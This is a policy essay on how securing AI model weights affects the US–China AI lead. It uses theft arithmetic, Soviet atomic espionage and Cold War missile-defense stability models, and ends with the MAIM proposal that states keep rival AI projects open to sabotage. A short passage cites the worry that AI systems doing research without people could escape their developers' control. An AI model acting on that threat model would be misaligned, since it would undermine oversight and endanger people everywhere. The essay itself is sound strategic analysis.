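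In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on competition with China called China's open-weight releases a deliberate state strategy. They cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also report that the leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and depend on state investors and subsidized computing. Unlike Soviet decoys, open-weight release is therefore not cheap, and China may not keep it up. Some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

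It also affects only the commercial side of a lead. An American company that loses customers to K3 may still have a better model for finding flaws in military networks, and a rival government would worry about that model whether or not it made money.

### When the strongest models stay inside the company

A company can stop others from distilling a model by not offering it to them. Anthropic came close in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview only to a small group of partners. In September, according to the House committees, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.AI) could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview. Restricting access had not stopped Zhipu from matching Mythos Preview in that skill within five months. Zhipu may have used its own research, answers from weaker American models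 that were on sale, or both. The agencies accuse it of distilling GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Opus.

Part of an internal model's ability can still reach the public. Lambert says leading companies use models they never release to write training data for the ones they sell. A rival that distills a model on sale is then learning indirectly from the internal one.

The leak would be smaller if a company kept its best model, and any models taught by it, almost entirely for its own research. That would sacrifice a lot of revenue, and in February 2026 Lambert did not expect any leading company to stop selling programmers access to its models soon. A company would have more reason to keep a model to itself if the model became good enough at AI research to be worth more inside the company than on the market. Aschenbrenner had this situation in mind when he warned about theft.

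A rival could not distill such a model or test its capabilities. The rival would have to do its own research, hire people who knew the methods, or steal the weights. Weight security would then protect much more than it does now, and Chinese officials would have a stronger reason to see it as a shield.

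## How much securing model weights lengthens a lead

Securing model weights stops a rival from closing the gap by stealing a finished model, but it does not put the company further ahead. How many months of lead this preserves depends on how far behind the rival is, how much of the gap a stolen model would close, and how soon the rival would have built an equally good model itself.

### What a lead consists of

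A company needs chips, data, algorithmic insights and talented people to build a leading model, and the weights are the result. Whoever steals the weights still has to find all four to build the next model.

| Source of the lead | How a rival could catch up | What weight security changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Making, buying or renting more of them | Nothing directly, though a thief avoids needing the chips that training takes |
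| Algorithmic insights | Its own research, published papers, hiring, spying | Little, though weights do reveal some of the methods behind them |
| Data | Paying experts, or distillation | Nothing |
| Talent | Educating or recruiting people | Nothing |
| Weights | Theft | Makes it harder |

Outsiders can measure the chips best. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centers for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite photographs of the cooling equipment to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They concluded that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world,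 has about 14 times as much.

The gap in chip production is wider still. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia. Chinese companies also have less money to spend. Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

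Insights are harder to count, but a RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives an idea of how much they matter. It cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, nearly a threefold reduction each year. Over a similar period, the computing power used to train leading models grew about fivefold a year. The two effects multiply, so a leading company's effective computing power grew about 15-fold a year.

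By these figures, a Chinese company that knew every American method but had only a fourteenth of the chips would have about as much effective computing power as the American leader had a year earlier. This estimate is rough because it compares two data centers rather than two companies' training runs, and Chinese companies also use foreign chips. Still, an advantage in chips alone could plausibly account for a lead of many months, even if the leader had no secrets.

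### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Chinese and American companies keep some of their models private, so outsiders cannot compare the two countries' best models directly. Most published estimates instead compare open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, with closed models that anyone can pay to use.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) finds the first day on which a closed model on sale scored as high as a given open-weight model on an index of many tests. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Several earlier open-weight models were between 71 and 130 days behind when they came out. Not all open-weight models are Chinese, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind.

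Other groups use different measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists separate estimates for general ability and for hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looks at the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. The essay *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

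| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
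| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest that open-weight models look better on tests whose questions developers can see in advance. If so, the shorter estimates may understate the gap. The gap also looks larger in hacking, the skill a rival government would probably care about most. But AISI found that the hacking gap, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, had since narrowed.

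All these estimates leave out unreleased models. Including them would probably widen the American lead, since American companies have the chips to train larger models, though Chinese companies hold some models back too. It is therefore reasonable to assume a nine-month gap between the best Chinese model and the best unreleased American one, though nobody has measured it. A November 2026 headline in Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave the same figure as a possible upper limit.

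### Why a stolen model loses value

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief that version of the model, but not the better ones the company trains later.

By Raschka's figures, for example, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it and 93 days behind on December 3, 29 days later, though the model hadn't changed. This is partly a matter of definition, because by this measure any fixed model falls one day further behind every day. A stolen copy would fall behind in the same way. It could still do everything it could do on the day of the theft, but the leader would have a better model, and the thief might soon have one too.

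The thief also needs chips to run the stolen model. A rival could run a few copies almost anywhere, but serving millions of customers or staffing a research program with AI takes far more chips. If Colossus 2 could run 100,000 copies of a model at once, Huawei's site in Horinger could run about 7,000. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes the related point that export controls have less effect on a single training run than on a whole industry that has to keep its models running.

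The shortage of chips matters less for some uses than others. Seven thousand copies of an expert hacker would be more than enough to attack a country's power grid, but they would be a poor replacement for a national AI industry.

### The expected loss from theft

Suppose that a rival is nine months behind the leader's best internal model. If it steals that model, it will be two months behind, because the leader keeps working while the rival copies the file and gets it running. The theft gains the rival seven months. Now suppose that better security lowers the chance of theft from 80 percent to 10 percent. The leader can then expect to keep 4.9 months that it would otherwise have lost:

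(0.80 − 0.10) × 7 months = 4.9 months

The expected lead just after the attempted theft rises from 3.4 months to 8.3. Both figures are averages, since in any one case the leader loses either seven months or nothing.

Both probabilities are guesses. The security expert whom Aschenbrenner quoted doubted that a private company could get the probability of theft below 10 percent. A company that reduced it only from 80 percent to 50 would preserve 2.1 months of its lead. The 80 percent may also be too high. Chinese companies' published models have stayed months behind even though American security was probably too weak to keep out a determined state, so either China has not been stealing the best weights or it has made little visible use of them.

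The figure of 4.9 months also holds only at the moment of the theft. Three months later, the stolen model is five months behind the leader. If the rival's own research has kept pace, its homemade models are still nine months behind, so the stolen model now puts it four months ahead of where it would otherwise be. After seven months, the rival has built a model as good as the one it stole, and the theft no longer gives it an advantage. If it could build that model in half the time, the advantage would last only three and a half months.

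| Case | Gain from theft | Expected months preserved by security |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of the theft | 7 months | 4.9 |
| Three months later | 4 months | 2.8 |
| Seven months later | None | 0 |
| Average over the first year | 2 months | 1.4 |
| Average if the rival could build an equal model in half the time | 1 month | 0.7 |
| Average if spies take the newest model every three months | 5.5 months | 3.9 |

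The last row assumes that each new copy is again two months behind and that the same 80 and 10 percent chances apply to the whole campaign. On those assumptions, keeping spies out permanently lengthens the lead much more than preventing a single theft, because each new theft replaces an outdated copy.

#### If the stolen model speeds up research

The figures so far leave out any help the stolen model gives to the rival's own research. But a model that can do AI research might leave a lasting benefit, as Aschenbrenner feared. If it made the rival's research 50 percent faster for seven months, the rival would do ten and a half months' work in that time and end up five and a half months behind instead of nine. The rival would keep that gain of three and a half months after the stolen model became outdated, because its own models would be better. Security that reduced the chance of theft as before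 would preserve about two and a half months of the lead on average. If the stolen model doubled the speed of research, the rival would gain seven months. Security would again preserve 4.9 months on average, but this time the loss from a theft would not fade.

A rival with few chips might not get a speedup that large. AI systems doing research need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas, and they would compete with the rival's human researchers for both.

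#### If the leader keeps a much better model to itself

A rival gains more from theft when the leader's best model is not on sale, because the rival cannot otherwise use it or distill from it. If the rival were 18 months behind such a model and theft again cut the gap to two months, the rival would gain 16 months. The same improvement in security would then preserve 11.2 months of the leader's lead.

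Months are also a poor measure of some kinds of damage. A rival that stole an exceptionally good hacking model could use it for a few weeks to break into military networks, and would keep that access long after the model was out of date.

### Soviet atomic espionage

The best historical comparison is Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a copy of the American plutonium design, on August 29, 1949, four years after the first American test. The essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reviews the main estimates of how much time the spies saved.

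The historian David Holloway thought that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which implies that spying saved it two to three years. On that estimate, the American monopoly would otherwise have lasted six or seven years, and spying shortened it by between a third and just over two-fifths. The essay treats Holloway's estimate as an informed guess because he did not derive it from a model of the Soviet program.

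Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists had to check the stolen information laboriously in case it was wrong or the Americans had planted it. But he grants that the information "surely saved much uncertainty". Two spies had independently supplied the plutonium design, which reassured people who expected to be executed if the first test failed. The essay mostly sides with Holloway, which seems reasonable because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one.

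Even two years may have mattered a great deal. According to the essay, Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would discourage the Americans from intervening. If that is right, a modest gain in time helped to start a war, and the length of a lead does not fully measure its importance.

The spies handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material, mostly on how to design the bomb and produce the materials for it. This was similar to stealing AI insights, since the Soviets still had to produce their own plutonium, much as a country with stolen insights still needs chips. Stealing weights would be closest to stealing a finished bomb, except that a bomb can be used only once, while weights can be copied indefinitely.

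They could make good use of the insights because they already had excellent physicists and engineers. China is in a similar position in AI. This makes theft more useful to it than to a country with no AI industry, but also means it would reach the same point fairly soon without stealing anything.

The Western allies tried to slow the Soviet program by buying up the world's best uranium ore. Information about the plutonium route, which needed less uranium, helped the Soviets get around the shortage. Stolen weights could similarly weaken American chip controls, because China would not need chips to train the model, though it would still need them to run it.

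Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at the Manhattan Project, offered to spy for the Soviet Union in 1944 because he did not want it to face "blackmail" at a peace conference. He thought the bomb would be dangerous if only one country had it. An employee of an American AI company could reason the same way, and better security for the weights would strengthen the argument by making the lead last longer.

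### Whether weights or insights are the better thing to protect

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that companies can protect the weights of their most capable models, mainly because the files are so large and so few people need them. He wrote the essay shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, in reply to people who think no company can stop a determined state from stealing its models. He agrees that it would be impractical for a company to keep most of its algorithmic insights secret.

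He also thinks weights ultimately matter more than insights. An insight is valuable only if it helps someone make better weights or use them more effectively. Both require chips, which governments can control to some extent. Most chips run finished models instead of training new ones, so whoever holds the best weights has an immediate advantage.

Brundage wants companies to make stealing a model much more expensive than building an equivalent one, not impossible. He mentions Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's nuclear program, which reportedly cost around a billion dollars. If stealing a model cost that much, a thief would often do better to spend the money on training one. But training such a model also takes chips and expertise, and a country short of both might still prefer to steal.

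The RAND report on insights supports the opposite view, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not recommend protecting insights at the expense of weights. They stress that a stolen insight can improve every model the rival trains afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. A country that learned the method before its inventors published it would not have had a finished model, but could have made all its later models more useful.

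The growth rates above suggest that if a rival suddenly learned everything the leader had discovered in the past year, its effective computing power would roughly triple. The leader's effective computing power grows 15-fold a year, so it takes about five months to triple. The rival would therefore gain about five months without adding any chips. That is less than the seven months it gains from theft in the worked example, but the gain would last longer if the rival would otherwise have taken a long time to discover the same methods.

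This calculation probably overstates what a spy could obtain. The threefold annual saving includes published methods, which a rival can read for free, and it assumes that the pace of 2012 to 2023 has continued. Insights can also age. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some stay valuable for years and others for only weeks before somebody else finds them or a better method replaces them. Some of the most useful knowledge is never written down, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which experiments are worth trying, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spies would have trouble passing that on.

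The restrictions needed to protect insights weaken the case for doing so. The RAND report describes 44 ways to obtain insights, from breaking into a network to listening to employees at a party. At the highest of its five levels of protection, researchers could not work from home or travel freely and might have to live on site. Nobody could work on more than one of the most sensitive projects, although AI research often depends on combining ideas from several. Brundage adds that many people at the leading American companies are not American citizens, so requiring security clearances for everyone could destroy the advantage the rules were meant to protect.

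Any security that slows research also reduces the lead directly. A company that did 10 percent less research for a year would lose about 1.2 months of its lead. At 50 percent, Brundage's example of an intolerable burden, it would lose six months, more than the 4.9 months that security preserved in the worked example. Weight security is less likely to slow research that much, because it interferes with fewer people's work.

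Brundage is therefore right about what to protect first, even if RAND is right that some insights are worth more than any single model. A company can do a great deal to protect its weights at a bearable cost, but much less to protect its insights. A foreign government might also find it easy to tell the two kinds of protection apart. An American company that guarded its weights but let its researchers publish, travel and change jobs would leave its rivals most of their current ways of catching up. If it moved those researchers into guarded housing and stopped them from talking to outsiders, it would look much more like the Manhattan Project.

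## Whether partial protection is worse than none

For some years, American AI companies will probably have security that stops some thieves and not others. Missile defense also raised the question of whether partial protection is worse than none. The serious argument in the 1980s was about partly effective shields, because a useless shield threatens nobody and perfect shields on both sides would make missiles pointless. Several American analysts tried to settle it with arithmetic. Glenn Kent, an air force general who worked at RAND, found that the danger was greatest when shields were partly effective.

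### How Kent measured the temptation to strike first

In a crisis, a leader who expects war has to compare striking first with waiting to be struck. Kent disliked the usual test of deterrence because it left out this comparison. Analysts instead compared what the Soviet Union would lose by attacking with what it would lose by doing nothing, which was zero, so attacking always looked foolish. Kent's memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008), explains how he turned the comparison between striking first and waiting into a number that covered both sides.

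He began with the cost of a nuclear war to each country:

cost = damage suffered + 0.3 × (1 − damage inflicted)

Damage is the share destroyed of what a country's leaders value, such as its people, its war industries and themselves. The second term counts the damage a country fails to do to its enemy. Kent gave it a weight of only 0.3 because he assumed that leaders care more about their own survival. His index then compares going first with going second:

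index = (US cost of striking first ÷ US cost of striking second) × (Soviet cost of striking first ÷ Soviet cost of striking second)

An index of 1 means that neither side can reduce its losses by going first. An index near 0 means that at least one side could escape almost unharmed by going first. Suppose two identical countries would each lose 80 percent of what they value if the other struck first and 50 percent if they struck first. Each country's total is 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.56 if it goes first and 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.95 if it goes second. The ratio of the first total to the second is 0.59 for each country, and the index is the product of the two ratios, 0.35.

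Kent's index measured what he called first-strike stability, the part of crisis stability that depends only on the weapons and how each side bases them. He left out panic, bad intelligence and misjudged intentions because he did not think anyone could quantify them. He used the index to compare one set of forces with another, and did not claim that any particular value was safe.

In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (1988), Kent, DeValk and Thaler found no undue instability in the superpowers' existing forces when neither side had defenses. They warned that cutting the number of weapons could reduce stability, because the types of weapon and their basing mattered more than the total. Dean Wilkening and Ken Watman also studied stability at RAND and published *Strategic Defenses and First-Strike Stability* in 1986.

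### What happens as a shield improves

Kent measured a shield by the number of warheads it could stop. If it can stop the rival's whole arsenal, its owner will survive no matter who shoots first. If it can stop only the warheads the rival would have left after a first strike, its owner survives only by attacking first. Kent called this "conditional survival", and it is the clearest case of a partial shield's danger, because it gives the owner a reason to strike first.

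His memoir works through an example with invented force sizes. The United States has 5,000 warheads, 2,000 of them on missiles in 1,000 silos and the rest on submarines at sea. The Soviet Union has 7,000 warheads, 5,000 of them accurate enough to attack silos. Each country has a shield that can stop 3,800 warheads.

If the Soviets fire their 5,000 accurate warheads at the silos, 1,200 get through and destroy about three-fifths of them, leaving 800 American warheads in silos and 3,000 on submarines. The Americans fire all 3,800 in reply, and the Soviet shield stops every one. If the Americans instead fire everything first, 1,200 warheads reach the Soviet Union. Although the two shields are equal, only the Soviet Union is tempted to strike first and rely on its shield to stop the reply. The United States gets no such benefit from going first, because the Soviet shield would stop all 1,500 of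 its accurate warheads before they reached any silos.

Repeating the calculation with shields of other sizes gives these approximate results:

| Warheads each shield can stop | American warheads that arrive if the Soviets strike first | American warheads that arrive if the Americans strike first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 400 | 2,000 |
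| 3,800 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 4,500 | 0 | 500 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

Without shields, the Soviet Union would face ruin whether or not it struck first, and a leader would have little reason to prefer 3,000 explosions to 5,000. With shields that stop 3,000 warheads, striking first would reduce the number that land from 2,000 to 400. Kent estimated that 2,000 would destroy about 55 percent of what the Soviet Union valued, so striking first might save much of the country. Shields that could stop every warhead would remove this incentive.

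Kent and Thaler found the same pattern with the real forces of about 1989. The index was fairly high with no defenses and high again when both countries had very strong ones. In between, it fell into what Kent called a "sinkhole", where American defenses could stop roughly 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and Soviet defenses 2,000 to 5,000. When Kent showed the chart to a senior official in the SDI program, the official said "This is where we want to be" and pointed near the lowest point.

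Kent's stability index was also fairly high when only one country had a strong shield. The undefended country would suffer terribly whether it shot first or second, so it had no reason to hurry. But its rival could threaten it almost freely, which the index leaves out because it measures only the temptation to shoot. An AI lead that nobody could copy might worry China mainly because the leader could use it to coerce China.

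Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, thought there might be a level of defense that could handle accidents and small attacks by third countries without undermining stability between the superpowers. The first planned stage of SDI seemed to exceed that level. Whether a defense counts as small depends on the size of the other side's arsenal, so America's 44 interceptors can be trivial to Russia and still worry China.

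The Office of Technology Assessment also thought intermediate levels of defense were the most dangerous, but did not quantify the danger. It thought that if defenses could save either most missile silos or most cities, but not both, each side might see striking first as its only chance of survival. It expected stability to improve again with stronger defenses. If they protected nearly all the missiles but only some cities, neither side would gain much by attacking first. The Office declined to give an overall verdict because it thought too much depended on the rest of both arsenals and on what each leader believed about them.

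In *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* (1984), Charles Glaser argued that even nearly perfect missile defenses would be fragile, because a small improvement in one side's missiles could change the balance completely. If 1 percent of 7,000 warheads got through, 70 would arrive. That would make little difference to a country that already expected thousands, but it would be a catastrophe for one that expected none. Glaser also thought that two countries that didn't fear nuclear retaliation might be more willing to fight a conventional war.

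In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a later paper on war in general, Trager (2024) also finds that the middle case is worse than either extreme, but for a different reason. When defense is easy, states need few arms to stay safe. When attack is very easy, wars are likely but short. When the attacker has a moderate advantage, states pay for large forces, and any wars that follow are long and destructive.

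Some nuclear models disagree with Kent's. According to *Interaction of strategic defenses with crisis stability*, defenses that attacked missiles both during the boost phase and in space would increase stability. *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* found that small and medium-sized American and Russian defenses usually reduced stability if the two countries were the only nuclear powers, but increased it if there were several. With several powers, the United States and Russia had more reason to attack first, but the others had less, and the second effect was greater. Because the result depends on how many nuclear powers are modeled, it is a weak basis for a general rule.

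### The case for a leaky shield

Supporters of missile defense thought that uncertainty would deter an attacker. Hoffman (1983) made this argument in *Ballistic Missile Defenses and U.S. National Security*, a study for the Pentagon by outside experts after Reagan's speech. Hoffman's team wanted to deploy limited defenses before a nearly perfect system was ready, because they thought even these would make Soviet planners doubt that they could destroy enough military targets for an attack to succeed.

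A shield can greatly reduce an attack's chance of success while letting most warheads through. Suppose an attack must destroy all of 20 command posts to succeed. If the attacker aims two warheads at each, and each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, the chance of destroying all 20 is about 82 percent without a shield. A shield that stops 30 percent of the warheads at random reduces it to about 5 percent.

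The attacker can compensate by sending more warheads. With four aimed at each command post, the chance of complete success rises to about 68 percent. The shield makes the attack more expensive, which may be enough to prevent it, but it also gives the attacker a reason to build more warheads.

Hoffman's team said that a shield would increase stability only if it could survive an attack, withstand countermeasures and compete favorably in cost with additional Soviet missiles, and if American offensive forces were not vulnerable either. Soviet engineers later estimated that countermeasures would cost a few percent as much as a Soviet SDI, so they would not have expected an American shield to meet the cost condition.

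The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* (1987) went further and blamed crisis instability on the absence of defenses. It argued that in an extreme crisis fear replaces calculation, and a country with only offensive missiles might launch them quickly to avoid losing them. This is a fair criticism of Kent's method, which assumes each shield's performance is known and leaves out fear.

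But doubt about how well a shield works can frighten a state as well as restrain it. A cautious leader of what Glaser calls a greedy state, who wants to start a war, will assume that the enemy's shield works well and hold back. A cautious leader of an insecure state, who fears being attacked, will make the same assumption and worry that the few missiles left after an attack would never get through.

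The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because both put great weight on protecting the retaliatory force. In *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, Kent and DeValk (1986) thought that the superpowers could build strong defenses without passing through a dangerous period. They considered this less likely if the defenses were vulnerable, or if both sides kept building silo-destroying weapons without making their own forces harder to destroy. An insecure leader with plenty of submarines at sea has less to fear from a rival's partial defense. All of this remains theory, because no two rivals have ever faced each other with defenses nearly as large as those in Kent's sinkhole.

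### Whom imperfect security keeps out

Weight security can be incomplete in several ways, and each leaves different people with access to the model.

| Protection | Who can still obtain the model's abilities | Who loses the chance |
|---|---|---|
| Stops criminals but not states (about level 3) | China, Russia and other states with capable hacking agencies | Criminals, terrorists and most commercial spies |
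| Stops most states but not the strongest (about level 4) | One or two powers that make the theft a top priority | Weaker states such as Iran and North Korea |
| Covers weights but not insights | Countries with the engineers and chips to train their own model | Groups that could run a model but not build one |

Security that stops only criminals from stealing model weights is the least likely to alarm China. It prevents the misuse that both governments say they fear, without making theft harder for China's intelligence services. An American who wants a long lead would object to stopping at that level because it leaves China the same chance of stealing the weights.

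At level 4, China could still steal a model, but only by using one of the few top-priority operations that a leading agency can mount in a year. It would probably save these operations for the most capable models, or for times when it was most worried. China might even prefer level 4 to level 3, since it could still steal the best American models when Russia and North Korea no longer could.

Level 4 could also mislead the American side. The company might never learn that a theft had succeeded. The government might then believe it was nine months ahead when its lead was really two, and press China harder than it otherwise would. The Chinese government would know the real gap but could not correct the mistake without admitting the theft.

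Protecting weights while leaving insights fairly open hinders weak actors more than strong ones. A terrorist group can do little with a training method, whereas a Chinese company with good engineers can use it to build its own model some months later. If the aim is to prevent misuse without persuading China that the United States wants to shut it out, this is the most promising kind of partial protection, though it also gives the leader the least control over how long its lead lasts.

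None of these arrangements has an obvious point at which partial protection is worse than none. Interceptors are most useful against a retaliation that a first strike has already weakened, but a government's attack on another country doesn't make its companies' model weights harder to steal. The danger of partially securing weights comes more from what a rival might do while security is still improving.

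### Acting before the locks are finished

In the earlier example, where a theft gained the rival seven months, cutting the chance of theft from 80 percent to 10 preserved 4.9 months of the leader's lead. A rival that waits until such an upgrade is finished gives up the same 4.9 months. If the upgrade cuts the chance only to 60 percent, waiting costs much less:

(0.80 − 0.60) × 7 months = 1.4 months

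Rushing also makes a theft more likely to fail. If haste lowers the chance of success from 80 percent to 60, a rushed theft gains the rival 4.2 months on average. Before the large upgrade, rushing is far better than waiting, which would gain the rival only 0.7 months on average. Before the small upgrade, rushing is no better than waiting, because a patient attempt afterwards would also succeed 60 percent of the time.

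A company might therefore try to improve its security in small steps. If the chance of theft falls from 80 percent to 60, then 40, 20 and finally 10, no single step sets the rival back more than 1.4 months. But the steps add up to 4.9 months, so dividing the upgrade helps only if the rival does not know the whole plan. Speed helps more reliably. If spies need six months to prepare an operation and the company finishes its upgrade in three, they learn of it too late to act first.

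By this reasoning, a large, slow and public upgrade gives a rival the strongest reason to act early, and the work on level 5 is such an upgrade, with a published draft standard and a timetable of years. But secrecy would make it harder for companies, chip suppliers and data center operators to agree on the same measures, as they have to, and for outside experts to find mistakes in the standard.

The incentive is weaker than the arithmetic suggests if China's best hackers are already working as hard as they can, because an announcement cannot speed them up. An announcement matters only if China has been holding back, perhaps to avoid exposure or because it expects its own research to be enough. Chinese models trail American ones by months, which suggests that China may have been holding back.

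A single early theft would also do little to help the rival through a long period of good security, unless the stolen model speeds up the rival's own research. A patient spy agency would do better to use the time before the upgrade to recruit an employee or plant a flaw in equipment that the new system will rely on, since either might still work afterward. Before improving its security, a company should therefore check for intruders who are already inside.

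Once the upgrade is complete, a rival no longer has a reason to hurry. The dispute over the THAAD missile defense battery in South Korea is a loose parallel. China put heavy pressure on South Korea during the installation and settled a few months after all the launchers had arrived. But China's pressure was economic and open, and other things changed in those months, including South Korea's president. Apart from this case, the argument about timing rests on theory and guessed probabilities.

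A rival may have reasons to act that are unrelated to theft. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), includes one by Karl Mueller on attacks against AI projects. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might attack because it thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive weapon, even if it is wrong. He lists hardening and concealing AI facilities among the ways to make such an attack look unlikely to succeed. These measures should help once they are in place, but while the work is under way, a government that already fears the project may think it is losing its last good chance to stop it.

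In the same collection, James Fearon doubts that AI will let anyone destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, or block its retaliation. If he is right, a country that falls behind in AI can still deter an invasion and has much less reason to risk an early attack. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is the long period of uncertainty before very capable AI arrives. Since outsiders cannot see how well a company guards its weights, a security upgrade that takes years adds to that uncertainty.

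### Whether theft speeds up a race or slows it down

Better security could also change how hard both sides work on AI. In the example, a successful theft always leaves the rival two months behind, however far ahead the leader's research was. The leader's expected lead is therefore:

expected lead = (chance of theft × 2 months) + (chance of no theft × research gap)

If the chance of theft is 80 percent, an extra month of research progress adds only 0.2 months to the leader's expected lead, because a thief will probably take the result. At 10 percent, it adds 0.9 months. The rival's own research also matters much more if it cannot steal the leader's. Good security therefore gives both sides more to gain from racing, which is bad for arms race stability.

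Aschenbrenner expected theft to have the opposite effect, since two countries only weeks apart in AI development might not dare to slow down for safety. Both effects could be real, because good security gives the leader more reason to press ahead but also more time to be careful. The formula cannot show which the leader would choose.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, formally models a related problem, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Surprisingly, the danger in the model rises when the teams know more about one another's progress. This result concerns learning how far a rival has got rather than stealing what it has built. Weight security does little to prevent such learning, because companies publish their models' test scores.

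## The proposal to keep AI projects vulnerable, modeled on the 1972 treaty

The 1972 treaty deliberately kept each superpower open to the other's missiles. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose something similar for AI. They want rival countries to agree not to fortify their most ambitious AI projects against one another, so that each could still disable the other's. They also count some kinds of security for model weights among the things that could upset the arrangement.

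### Why a state would disable a rival's project

The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country with sole control of it might soon invent weapons that no other country could resist. The paper lists a missile shield among these weapons, so an AI lead might eventually produce the defense that Reagan asked for in 1983.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the paper's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) worry most about "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. They think it could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. The developers might also lose control of the result, which would endanger every country, including their allies. A rival would therefore have a reason to stop the project whether it expected the project to succeed or to go wrong.

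Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that powerful states would sabotage any rival AI project that sought dominance, rather than wait to see the outcome. They call this deterrence regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The sabotage could escalate from covert interference to open attack, and a government that expected this would hold back. They think the conditions for MAIM already exist, because leading AI projects need enormous data centers that are hard to hide or bury, and most companies' security is lax.

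MAIM's name imitates mutual assured destruction, which deters an attack by threatening punishment afterward. MAIM would instead stop a project before it was finished, so it needs no retaliatory force and can work even if nobody finds out who stopped it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear program.

How likely is any of this? Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the prediction into three steps. China would have to expect that an American superintelligence would leave it nearly powerless (70 percent), then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage (60 percent), and the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent):

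0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.25

These are one researcher's guesses, and the steps affect one another, since China is less likely to act if it expects the Americans to fight back. But even a one-in-four chance would be reason to think about what makes sabotage more or less likely.

### An understanding against fortification

Hendrycks and colleagues take the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to show that mutual deterrence needed upkeep, and that the superpowers had to agree to stay vulnerable. They want governments to do the same for AI projects. They doubt that anyone could fortify a huge data center at a bearable cost, but they worry that "rumors alone can spark fears" that a rival is trying. They therefore recommend "formal understandings not to pursue such fortifications".

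McNamara's planning supports the point about rumors, since he prepared for a much larger Soviet missile defense than the one he could see. But he had years to respond. A government that believed a rival was about to hand its research over to AI might think it had only months, and attack while the project was still vulnerable.

The paper leaves the terms of the understanding open, and they would be hard to write. The 1972 treaty mostly limited things that satellites could see. Data centers already have guards, fences and backup power to deal with burglars and storms, so an agreement would have to define when these ordinary precautions became fortification. A ban on building underground would be fairly easy to check, but it would be harder to check whether a computer network was protected too well.

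### Which thieves to keep out

The paper says companies should protect model weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, which is roughly what RAND's security level 3 is for. But it calls "superpower-proof" security implausible, and argues that attempting it would be "ineffective, self-destructive" and would make escalation more likely.

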